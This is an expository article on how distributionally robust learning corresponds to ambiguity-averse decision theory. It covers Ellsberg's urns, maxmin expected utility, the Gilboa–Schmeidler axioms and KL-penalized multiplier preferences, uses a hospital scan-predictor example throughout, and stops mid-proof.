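# Distributionally robust learning and ambiguity-averse decision theory: how they correspond

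## What question do robust learning and the theory of ambiguity both answer?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to choose a decision, such as the settings of a predictive model, when nobody knows for certain which probabilities govern the results. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary optimization with a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and selects the decision whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest. The theory of ambiguity is a branch of decision theory, developed mostly by economists, that studies choice when the probabilities are unknown. Both address the question of how to compare options by their average results when it is unclear which distribution to use for the average. People who use DRO usually start with an objective to minimize, while decision theorists start with a pattern of preferences and work out which objective,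 if any, an agent with those preferences must be pursuing.

### A model and the data it will meet

A loss function puts a number on how badly a model does on one piece of data. Expected loss is the average of that number over a probability distribution. In the notation of Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, a model with parameters $\theta$ has expected loss

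$$\mathcal{R}_p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[h(\theta, \xi)],$$

where $\xi$ is a data point, $h$ the loss and $p$ the distribution of the data. Ideally $p$ would be the true distribution, but all that anyone has is a sample $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ from it. The usual remedy is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the sample:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(\theta, \xi_i).$$

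This is the same as minimizing expected loss under the empirical distribution, the one that gives each training example probability $1/n$.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read two kinds of scan, common and rare. In the training data, 90% of scans are common and 10% are rare, but the share of rare scans when the model is in use, $p$, is unknown. The hospital can choose predictor F, which is good at common scans and poor at rare ones, or predictor G, which is mediocre at both.

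| Predictor | Loss on a common scan | Loss on a rare scan | Expected loss at rare share p | Expected loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 6 | 1 + 5p | 1.5 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

ERM picks F because its expected loss is 1.5, compared with 2 for G. The two expected losses are equal when 1 + 5p = 2, which gives p = 0.2, and G is the better model when p is higher. If three scans in ten turn out to be rare, F's expected loss is 2.5 per scan, and the hospital would have done better with G.

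The rare share could differ from 0.1 through sampling error alone. If the training set held only 20 scans, two of them rare, the true share could plausibly be 0.2, which would produce two or fewer rare scans about a fifth of the time. With 100 scans, ten of them rare, a true share of 0.2 would be much less plausible, because it would produce ten or fewer rare scans less than one time in a hundred. Choosing the model with the lowest training loss from many candidates makes the problem worse. That model's lead tends to be partly due to chance, so its training loss understates its loss in use. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note that different research communities found this effect separately and named it the optimizer's curse, optimization bias or overfitting.

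The other source of error is shift, a difference between the population that supplied the training data and the population the model is used on. For example, a model may be trained on scans from a general clinic and then installed at a referral center, where other doctors send their unusual cases. More scans from the clinic would reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the two populations.

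### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe such a choice using states, which are the ways the uncertain world may turn out; acts, which assign a consequence to every state; and a preference relation, which ranks the acts. In the scan example, the states are "the next scan is common" and "the next scan is rare". The predictors are the acts, and F yields losses (1, 6) while G yields (2, 2). Utility is loss with the sign reversed. Bariletto and colleagues instead treat the unknown distribution as the state, so F becomes the function that takes each rare share p to the expected loss 1 + 5p. That reading suits criteria that put probabilities on the candidate distributions, but the parallel to a bet is easier to see when the scan is the state.

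In the classical theory, an agent's ranking of acts amounts to maximizing expected utility when it meets certain conditions. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles, and an act that does at least as well as another in every state must not rank below it. Two further conditions, a kind of continuity and the requirement that the agent prefer at least one act to another, are mostly technical. The substantive condition is independence, which requires that an agent who prefers act f to act g also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h.

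Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain the appeal of independence with a coin flip. An agent who prefers f to g chooses which of the two it will get if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, it gets h regardless. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so the agent should choose f. The statistician Leonard Savage included a closely related condition in his 1954 axioms, with an uncertain event in place of the coin, and called it the sure-thing principle.

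An agent that meets all the conditions behaves as if it had a utility function and a single probability distribution over the states, and ranked acts by expected utility. ERM fits this description, using the empirical distribution. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's choices are consistent with one another. A hospital that picks F because it believes the rare share is 0.1 is consistent but may be wrong about the share.

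The theorem also gave economists a way to measure belief. If someone would rather win a prize if event A happens than win the same prize if event B happens, economists infer that they think A is more likely. As long as people choose as the axioms require, every uncertainty can be expressed as a probability.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a situation in which many thoughtful people violate Savage's axioms. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each color. The other holds them in a proportion the subject knows nothing about. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball pays 100 dollars and a wrong one pays nothing.

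People typically do not care which color they bet on within either urn. But most prefer the 50/50 urn for a bet on red, and they also prefer it for a bet on black. No probability is consistent with these choices. Let q be the subject's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red requires q < 1/2. Preferring it for black requires 1 − q < 1/2, which means q > 1/2. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices either, because with only two prizes, an expected-utility maximizer prefers the bet with the higher chance of winning, whatever the utility of 100 dollars.

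A coin shows how the choices collide with independence. Suppose that the subject bets on the unknown urn but lets a fair coin pick the color. If r of the 100 balls are red, the chance of winning is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{r}{100} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{100-r}{100} = \tfrac12,$$

whatever r is. The coin has turned two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds. Independence requires a person who is indifferent between the two colors to be indifferent to the coin as well, yet the coin delivers the very chance that made the 50/50 urn attractive. Ellsberg saw this way out and closed it by never letting his subjects choose both urn and color. The arithmetic does lean on an assumption, that a coin tossed before the draw is as good as one tossed after it. A person who has already seen the coin land on red is holding an ambiguous bet again.

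Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) argue in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that the independence axiom doesn't account for this kind of hedging. The same observation led to the formal definition of ambiguity aversion, which says that an ambiguity-averse agent weakly prefers a mixture of two equally good acts to either act alone.

Ellsberg collected his answers about the urns informally, from colleagues and others who faced a purely hypothetical choice. That would be weak evidence of how people in general behave, though a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman had given similar results, and experimenters have since confirmed the pattern in a related problem with a single urn. But Savage had offered his axioms as rules that a reasonable person would want to obey, and Ellsberg wanted to test whether reasonable people would correct their choices once they saw the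 conflict. Some never violated the axioms, among them the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked, violated them and stood by their choices after thinking it over.

Ellsberg also supposed that people had drawn two balls from the unknown urn, one of each color, or four, two of each. They were less reluctant to bet on that urn, but some reluctance remained. Sample size was therefore only part of what he meant by ambiguity. He defined ambiguity as a quality of one's information, "depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information", and observed that it can be high even when information is plentiful, if the information conflicts or its relevance is in doubt. In the scan example, twenty scans are too few to estimate the rare share precisely, and even a million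 may be irrelevant if they come from the wrong clinic.

Economists now speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when they are not. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave the first formal account of beliefs that may have no numerical probability. Many writers trace the distinction between risk and ambiguity to Frank Knight's book on profit, published the same year, which separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". But Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight's uncertainty lacked objective probabilities, the kind one can deduce or count, and that he expected people to form estimates anyway and act on them as on any other odds. Knight had even imagined almost the same urn comparison and concluded that the ignorant bettor would have to treat the chances as equal.

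### Two histories

Worst-case reasoning about unknown probabilities is older than Ellsberg's paper. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, wrote in 1950 that minimizing the maximum expected loss is generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution. The crudest form of this reasoning, which considers only the worst payoff, does not explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urn bets, because every bet has a worst payoff of zero and anyone using this rule would be indifferent among them.

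Gilboa and Schmeidler applied the pessimism to probabilities instead of payoffs. In their theory, a subject who has too little information to settle on one distribution for the unknown urn considers several and values each bet by its lowest expected utility among them. Someone who thinks the unknown urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls values a bet on either color at a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the known urn. Schmeidler had already found axioms in the early 1980s for a related theory, in which beliefs are like probabilities but need not be additive. The joint paper, published in 1989, gave axioms for the worst-case rule and linked it to Wald's work.

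The engineering line began with an inventory problem. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) concerns a seller who must order goods before knowing demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues report that DRO researchers commonly credit him with pioneering their approach.

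In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a cruder approach, robust optimization, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst value that the uncertain quantities can take within a set. Researchers mostly neglected the idea until the late 1990s, when several groups revived and extended it. Its weakness is excess caution. In the scan example, F can lose 6 and G can lose at most 2, so robust optimization chooses G even if only one scan in a million is rare. DRO instead guards against the worst distribution. If the share of rare scans can be anything up to some limit, F's worst expected loss is 1 + 5 times that limit, and DRO chooses G only when the limit exceeds 0.2. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already made the same change, from considering the worst outcome to considering the worst average.

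Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, contained every distribution with given moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets included some that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets that contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The distance limit, or radius, can shrink as data accumulate, and at radius zero the method is ERM. By then DRO had reached machine learning, where researchers showed that training with several standard regularizers, penalties that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, amounts to minimizing the worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set.

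The two literatures developed with little contact. Bariletto and colleagues find that earlier work on robustness mostly mentioned the resemblance in passing and considered only the maxmin rule. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) starts from preference theory and presents DRO as an extension of that rule, in which the set of distributions represents the agent's ambiguity and a separate statistic, not necessarily the expectation, represents its attitude to known risks. Kuhn and colleagues count maxmin expected utility among the theoretical foundations of DRO, and add support from psychology and neuroscience, including evidence that rhesus macaques avoid ambiguous gambles for juice. Such findings show that the aversion is widespread, but they give a hospital little reason to build it into a model that reads scans. Ellsberg came closer to giving a reason when he asked whether people who understand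 the axioms, and see that they are breaking them, still want to choose that way.

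## When is training against an ambiguity set the same as maxmin expected utility?

Suppose the hospital's staff are sure only that the share p of rare scans lies between 0.05 and 0.3. F's expected loss in that range is highest at p = 0.3, where it is 2.5. G's expected loss is always 2, so DRO chooses G. Now take an agent with maxmin expected utility who considers the same range and whose utility is the negative of the loss. The agent values F at −2.5 and G at −2, and so also chooses G.

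So far the agreement is only arithmetic, since the highest loss is the lowest utility with the sign changed. But the maxmin rule also has an axiomatic foundation, which the DRO formula lacks on its own. Gilboa and Schmeidler started from conditions on preferences that involve neither a set of distributions nor a worst case, and proved that an agent meets those conditions exactly when its choices follow the rule for some set. Writers on DRO often cite this result. *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* (2025), for instance, credits it with the theoretical appeal of the min-max formulation. The theorem supports DRO only to the extent that it carries over to the DRO setting.

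### The axioms and the set they produce

Gilboa and Schmeidler use a setup that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which the consequence of an act in each state is a lottery with known odds. Two acts can then be mixed state by state. In the scan example, mixing two predictors equally means flipping a fair coin for each scan to choose which one reads it, so the expected loss on each kind of scan is the average of their two losses. An act is constant if it has the same consequence in every state. G is constant because it loses 2 on either kind of scan.

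Of the conditions for expected utility, only independence goes, and two weaker conditions replace it. Write $f \succ g$ when the agent strictly prefers f to g, $f \succsim g$ when it weakly prefers f, and $f \sim g$ when it is indifferent. Certainty independence is the old axiom restricted to mixtures with a constant act h. For any weight $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$f \succ g \iff \alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succ \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h.$$

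Uncertainty aversion is the familiar condition on hedging, the one that defines ambiguity aversion:

$$f \sim g \implies \alpha f + (1-\alpha) g \succsim f.$$

A third predictor, H, shows why independence is restricted to mixtures with constant acts. H loses 2.6 on a common scan and 0.6 on a rare one, so its expected loss is 2.6 − 2p, which peaks at 2.5 when p = 0.05. F and H therefore tie. But their expected losses peak at opposite ends of the range of p, so an equal mixture of the two, which loses 1.8 on common scans and 3.3 on rare ones, has a worst case of only 2.25. Full independence would rule out this improvement, because an agent indifferent between F and H would have to be indifferent between H and the mixture. If F and H are each mixed equally with a constant act that loses 3 on every scan, both worst cases become 2.75, so the two still tie. Mixing with a constant act doesn't change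 the comparison, because a constant loss can't offset a predictor's higher losses on one type of scan.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also defend the weaker axiom on psychological grounds. A person who prefers f to g can more easily picture each act mixed with a constant act than with an arbitrary third act, and so is less likely to reverse the preference.

An agent can satisfy certainty independence whether it likes or dislikes hedging. For example, an optimist who scores each predictor by its lowest expected loss over the range also satisfies it. For the optimist, a mixture of two tied acts is never better than either one, because the distribution that gives one act its lowest expected loss may not do the same for the other. Uncertainty aversion rules out this agent unless its range contains only one distribution.

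The theorem is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a nonempty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions over the states such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f(s))\,dP(s) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g(s))\,dP(s).$$

The agent's preferences determine C uniquely and u up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

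### How the proof gets from preferences to a set

The proof assigns a score to every act and then shows that the score must be a minimum of expectations. Among constant acts, certainty independence is ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives u. By continuity, every other act is exactly as good as some constant act, and we take that constant act's utility as its score. Because the ranking respects dominance, the score depends only on the act's utility profile $a$, which lists its utility in each state. We write the score as $I(a)$.

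Certainty independence makes scores scale and shift along with profiles. For any positive number $\lambda$ and any constant k,

$$I(\lambda a) = \lambda I(a), \qquad I(a + k) = I(a) + k.$$

Uncertainty aversion adds the inequality $I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$. If a and b have equal scores, the inequality is the axiom after rescaling. If their scores differ, we can add a constant to the lower-scoring profile to make the scores equal, apply the axiom, and then subtract the constant.

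The rest of the proof uses a separating hyperplane. The profiles that score above 1 form a convex set. For an act whose profile b has a positive score $I(b)$, a second convex set consists of the profiles that nowhere exceed 1, those that nowhere exceed $b/I(b)$, and all mixtures of the two. No profile in the second set scores above 1, so the sets do not overlap and a hyperplane separates them. After rescaling, the hyperplane's coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the states. Under this distribution, the expected utility of b equals its score, and no other act has an expected utility below its own score. Adding a constant to the profile extends the argument to acts with negative scores.

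We repeat the construction for every act, then close the resulting collection under mixtures and limits to get C. For the hospital's range, the construction gives p = 0.3 for F and p = 0.05 for H, and mixtures of the two supply every share in between, which completes the set.

The converse is much easier to prove. Any agent who takes the minimum of expected utility over such a set satisfies all the axioms.

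### The translation

| Decision theory | Robust learning | Scan example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Data point ξ | The next scan is common or rare |
| Act | Model with parameters θ | F or G |
| Consequence in a state | Loss h(θ, ξ) | 1 or 6 for F; 2 for G |
| Utility | Loss with the sign reversed | −1 or −6 for F; −2 for G |
| Set of priors C | Ambiguity set 𝒫 | Rare shares from 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Lowest expected utility | Highest expected loss, sign reversed | −2.5 for F; −2 for G |
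| Available acts | Model class | F and G |

With these substitutions the two problems have the same solutions, because

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[h(\theta, \xi)] \;=\; -\max_{\theta} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[-h(\theta, \xi)].$$

Bariletto and colleagues, with the data distribution p as their state, arrive at the same place by another route. A prior is then a probability distribution Q over data distributions, and the literal counterpart of the maxmin rule is

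$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[\mathcal{R}_p(\theta)]$$

for some set $\mathcal{Q}$ of such priors. This looks like a more complicated object than DRO, with an extra layer of probability. One averaging step removes the layer. Let $p_Q$ be the mixture of data distributions that results from weighting each p by Q. With the averages written as integrals,

$$\int \mathcal{R}_p(\theta)\,dQ(p) = \iint h(\theta, \xi)\,dp(\xi)\,dQ(p) = \int h(\theta, \xi)\,dp_Q(\xi) = \mathcal{R}_{p_Q}(\theta).$$

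Suppose Q gives even odds to rare shares of 0.1 and 0.3. F's expected loss is 1.5 at 0.1 and 2.5 at 0.3, which averages to 2, the same as its expected loss at a rare share of 0.2. Since expected loss is linear in the distribution, any prior over shares gives the same expected loss as its average share, and the maximum over $\mathcal{Q}$ is a maximum over those averages.

Bariletto and colleagues describe the data-level formula as somewhat more general, because its ambiguity set need not consist of such averages, but the extra generality is slight. Any distribution $p$ is the average under the prior that puts all its weight on $p$, so a convex $\mathcal{Q}$ can produce any convex ambiguity set but no others. Replacing a nonconvex ambiguity set with its convex hull leaves every worst-case expected loss unchanged.

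The two readings still describe different kinds of ignorance. In *Model Uncertainty*, Marinacci (2015) separates uncertainty about states within a probability model from uncertainty about which model is true. In the hospital example, the first is uncertainty about whether the next scan will be rare, given the share of rare scans, and the second is uncertainty about that share. Over ten thousand scans, a predictor's average loss will be close to its expected loss at the true share, so uncertainty about single scans mostly averages out, while uncertainty about the share remains. The distribution is therefore the more natural choice of state for a predictor that will be used for a long time.

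On this reading, DRO over the range from 0.05 to 0.3 describes an agent who has no view about how to weight the candidate shares, so $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible weighting. The worst weighting puts all the weight on the worst share, which gives Wald's minimax rule with the distribution in the role of the state. Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out this interpretation of their own theorem, with C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem.

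The reduction depends on averaging the expected losses without transforming them first. If the criterion applies a nonlinear function to them before averaging, as the smooth ambiguity model does, two priors with the same average share can give different results.

### Technical mismatches

A learner may consider a handful of candidate distributions, while the theorem gives a closed convex set, but this difference has no effect on choice. Expected loss is linear in p, so its maximum over a set equals its maximum over the set's convex hull. A hospital that considers only the shares 0.05 and 0.3 therefore gets the same scores, 2.5 and 2, as one that also considers every share in between, and nobody could tell from their choices which hospital was which.

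Convexity does matter when the score is not an expectation. Melo's (2026) *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* studies agents who face an unknown prior and incur a cost for the information they gather before choosing. That cost is not linear in the prior, so replacing a set with its convex hull can lower the worst case, and Melo assumes a compact, convex ambiguity set.

The correspondence is a little harder to establish when losses are unbounded. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove their theorem for acts with finitely many consequences and extend it to bounded acts, but squared error is unbounded. If an ambiguity set allows even a small probability to move to arbitrarily distant data points, the worst-case squared error of every linear predictor can be infinite, and the criterion then can't rank the predictors. People who design ambiguity sets have to avoid this anyway, so it limits which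 sets are usable more than it counts against the correspondence.

### A ranking of all acts or of a few models

The axioms concern preferences over every act, including constant acts, bets on single events and all mixtures, but a learner compares only the models in its class. If F and G are the only options, choosing G is compatible with any range of shares whose upper end is above 0.2. It is also compatible with expected utility, since an agent who believed the share was 0.25 would pick G too.

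More choices would narrow this down. With the range from 0.05 to 0.3, a bet that yields one unit of utility if the next scan is rare is worth as much to the agent as a certain 0.05 units. The same bet on a common scan is worth 0.7 units, because 0.7 is the lowest probability of a common scan in the range. These two values give both ends of the set, 0.05 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

With three or more states, bets on events are no longer enough to identify the set, because different sets can share the same lowest probability for every event. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) consider an experimenter who records choices between pairs of acts. They measure a theory's flexibility by its VC dimension, a concept from machine learning. Here it is the largest number of pairs the experimenter could select such that the theory fits every possible pattern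 of answers. For expected utility, the VC dimension grows only in proportion to the number of states. With ten states, any 11 choices have some pattern of answers that expected utility cannot fit. For maxmin expected utility with at least three states, the VC dimension is infinite, so no number of choices guarantees that an observer can recover the agent's set well enough to predict its next choice. Basu and Echenique assume that utility is linear in money and put no restriction on the set, and they conclude from the result that restrictions are needed. One possible restriction is to require the set to be a ball around a known reference distribution.

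This gap matters little to someone training a model, because they already have the formula, and it ranks every conceivable act, whether or not the model class contains it. That ranking satisfies the axioms by the easy direction of the theorem. The gap is serious for an outsider who sees only which model the hospital installed and wants to infer the hospital's attitude to ambiguity.

A hospital that must choose either F or H without randomizing can do no better than a worst case of 2.5, although the mixture would achieve 2.25. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a third network rather than the mixture in the axioms, and its loss on a given scan may be above or below the average of the other two networks' losses.

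### Loss as a measure of harm

In the theorem, u is derived from the agent's choices among lotteries with known odds, so it reflects how much worse the agent considers a loss of 6 than a loss of 2. A learner has to supply the loss function, and mathematical convenience is a major reason for using the common ones, such as squared error or the negative logarithm of a predicted probability. These losses may therefore not reflect how much worse anyone considers one error than another. Changing the zero point and unit cannot correct this, because it leaves the relative sizes of the differences between losses unchanged.

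Changing how losses translate into harm can change the decision while the ambiguity set stays fixed. If the harm from a misread rare scan levels off, so that F's loss of 6 does only as much damage as a loss of 4 would, F's worst case over the range becomes 1 + 3(0.3) = 1.9. This is below G's 2, so the robust choice switches from G to F. If harm instead grows with the square of the loss, F's harms are 1 and 36 and G's are 4 and 4. G then has the lower average harm even at the training share of 0.1, at 4 compared with 4.5 for F, so the hospital would choose G without robustness.

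Expected utility has the same requirement, so ERM has no advantage here. The choice of loss can matter more in a robust method, because with more than two kinds of scan the shape of the loss also affects which distribution is worst. *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* states that it is "not obvious at all" how a decision maker should specify a utility function, and also works with a broad class of other criteria. A hospital that trains on a convenient loss is still minimizing the worst-case average of that loss, but the axioms justify the result only if the loss reflects what the hospital cares about.

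### Where the set comes from

The most consequential difference is where the set comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from preferences, as whatever set makes the formula reproduce the agent's choices. A learner instead starts by specifying a set, which then determines the choices. Melo's model is typical. It takes the worst case over priors, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do, but defines the set as all priors within a fixed divergence of a benchmark. Kuhn and colleagues describe an ambiguity set in general as the distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information. Marinacci, following classical statistics, also takes the set of possible models as given.

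Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) argue in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that the theorem gives no grounds for reading C in the same way, as the set of distributions consistent with the agent's information, because that information does not appear in the theorem. Somebody who has been told that the share is between 0.05 and 0.3 can satisfy every axiom while acting on a narrower range, or on one number.

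Gajdos and colleagues therefore put information into the theory. Their agent ranks pairs, each made up of an act and a set P of distributions known to contain the true one. From axioms on these preferences they derive a maxmin rule over a second set, $\varphi(P)$, which the agent selects from within P. If $\varphi(P)$ is the whole of P, the agent is as pessimistic as the information allows, and this is the case that matches DRO. If it is a single distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility. Under further axioms the selection takes a simple form,

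$$\varphi(P) = (1-\varepsilon)\{s(P)\} + \varepsilon P,$$

which shrinks P toward a central point $s(P)$ by an amount that depends on the agent's preferences. For an interval the central point is the midpoint, so the hospital's range shrinks toward 0.175 and its upper end becomes 0.175 + 0.125ε. F's worst case is then 1.875 + 0.625ε. It stays below G's loss of 2 as long as ε is less than 0.2. Two hospitals can thus have the same information, and both satisfy the axioms, and still install different predictors.

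Stronger axioms do lead to the worst case over the whole stated set. Gajdos and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Wang, in which information consists of a set of distributions and one especially salient distribution, much like a reference distribution in DRO. Under Wang's axiom of ambiguity aversion, the agent must take the minimum over the entire set. Someone who accepts Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms may reasonably reject this one. In *Ambiguity and robust statistics*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2013) note that earlier writers had only hinted at an analogy between maxmin preferences and minimax methods in statistics, and they work out the conditions under which the two are equivalent.

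The axioms also don't determine how to build the set from data, because the theorem describes one ranking at one time. A hospital might use one range after 20 scans and a narrower one after 100. Each ranking would satisfy the axioms, but the axioms wouldn't connect the two. They also don't limit how wide the range should be. If the hospital had decided that the rare share could not exceed 0.15, F's worst case would have been 1.75 and F would have ranked first, and that ranking would have satisfied the same axioms.

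## What preferences does a KL-penalized worst case express?

A hospital that takes the worst case over rare shares from 0.05 to 0.3 gives shares of 0.1 and 0.3 equal standing but ignores a share of 0.31. A penalty is more gradual, because the learner considers every distribution but subtracts from each one's expected loss an amount that grows with that distribution's distance from a reference distribution. When the distance is KL divergence, the worst case has a simple closed form, which also makes this kind of ambiguity aversion hard to distinguish from an ordinary dislike of large losses.

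### Variational and multiplier preferences

The economists Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatized the general case in 2006. Their agent ranks acts by

$$V(f) = \min_{P}\left\{\int u(f(s))\,dP(s) + c(P)\right\},$$

where the minimum runs over all distributions on the states and $c(P)$ is a cost between zero and infinity. Economists call these variational preferences. Apart from a technical continuity condition, the cost only has to be convex and to equal zero for at least one distribution. A low cost means that the agent takes a distribution seriously, so lower costs mean more aversion to ambiguity. A cost of zero inside a closed convex set and infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility.

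The axioms keep uncertainty aversion but weaken certainty independence. In the version that Strzalecki (2011) gives in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, the condition is that for any constant acts h and h′,

$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succsim \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h \implies \alpha f + (1-\alpha)h' \succsim \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h'.$$

Swapping one constant act for another cannot reverse a ranking, but changing the weight α can, because a larger α raises the stakes and a variational agent may worry more about ambiguity when they are higher. In the notation of the maxmin proof, adding a constant to a profile still adds the same constant to its score, but multiplying a profile by a positive constant no longer has to multiply its score by that constant.

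Multiplier preferences are the special case in which the cost is a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference distribution q. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed them in 2001 for an agent who has a best guess about the probabilities but does not fully trust it. For a loss $\ell$, the criterion to minimize is

$$\max_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right].$$

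The number λ > 0 measures trust in q. As λ grows, the criterion approaches expected loss under q, which is ERM if q is the empirical distribution. As λ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the highest loss among outcomes that have positive probability under q. The KL divergence is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q, so with an empirical q the worst case can only reweight the training examples. If the hospital's training data contained no rare scans, this penalty would give the hospital no protection against them at any λ.

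### The closed form

For finitely many data points, define

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right], \qquad p^*(\xi) = \frac{q(\xi)\,e^{\ell(\xi)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms in the second definition gives $\ell = \lambda \log Z + \lambda \log (p^*/q)$. If we put this in place of the loss, then for every p that q does not rule out,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

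A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The right side is therefore largest at $p = p^*$, and

$$\max_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\} = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

The worst-case distribution $p^*$ gives each data point a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$, where $\ell$ is the loss at that point.

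Let the hospital's reference share of rare scans be 0.1. At λ = 5, F scores

$$5\log\!\left(0.9\,e^{1/5} + 0.1\,e^{6/5}\right) = 1.79.$$

G has the same loss on every scan, so it scores 2 at every λ. The hospital chooses F at λ = 5, but at λ = 2 F scores 2.50 and the hospital chooses G. The choice switches at a λ of about 3.3. Rare scans make up 0.232 of F's worst-case distribution at λ = 5 and 0.575 at λ = 2.

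QuantEcon's lecture notes *Risk and Model Uncertainty* expand the closed form in a series. Rewritten for losses, the first two terms are the mean and 1/(2λ) times the variance. Their sum is exact when the loss is normally distributed. F has a mean loss of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so at λ = 5 the sum is 1.725. The exact value is 0.07 higher, mostly because F's loss is skewed, with rare losses much larger than its usual ones.

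With the empirical distribution as q, the learner minimizes

$$\lambda \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{h(\theta,\xi_i)/\lambda}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call this exponentially tilted ERM and usually write t for 1/λ. Its gradient is an average of the gradients on the single examples, weighted by $p^*$, so high-loss examples count for more. A negative t makes high-loss examples count for less, which is useful if they are mislabeled. The worst case then becomes a best case. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows this by writing both cases as one formula, under its name from mathematical finance, the entropic risk measure. For positive t, it is a convex risk measure.

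### Why KL and not another divergence

Other divergences would also give variational preferences. Strzalecki showed that the axiom distinguishing KL from the rest is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on those outcomes. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) give a statistical example in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*. A researcher plans to check whether an experiment followed its protocol, use one of two estimators if it did, and use a third procedure if it did not. The principle requires that the choice between the two estimators not depend on the third procedure.

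Strzalecki's theorem requires at least three disjoint events that matter to the agent, so the hospital example needs a third kind of scan. Under the theorem, an agent with variational preferences satisfies the sure-thing principle exactly when it has multiplier preferences, with expected utility as the limiting case of infinite λ. The theorem also assumes a continuity condition, which matters only for infinite state spaces. The agent's choices determine q uniquely. They also determine λ once the scale of utility is fixed, and doubling every utility doubles λ.

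The principle can fail under a different penalty. Suppose half of all scans are type C, a quarter are type A and a quarter are type B. One predictor has a loss of 0 on A and 4 on B, another has a loss of 2.4 on both, and the two have the same loss on C. The penalty is λ times half the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the probabilities. For these predictors, the score is exactly the mean loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2λ. The scores at λ = 5 are as follows.

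| Shared loss on C | Loses 0 on A, 4 on B | Loses 2.4 on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The first predictor is better when both have zero loss on C, but the second is better when both have a loss of 4 there. With a KL penalty at λ = 5, the first is slightly better whatever their shared loss on C is, because that loss adds the same term to both averages of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$.

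The proof combines two facts. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, means that the agent ranks acts by $\int \varphi(u(f(s)))\,dq(s)$ for some increasing function φ. The variational axioms mean that adding a constant k to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged. An expected-utility ranking determines its function up to a zero point and a unit, so for every k there must be numbers $a(k) > 0$ and $b(k)$ with

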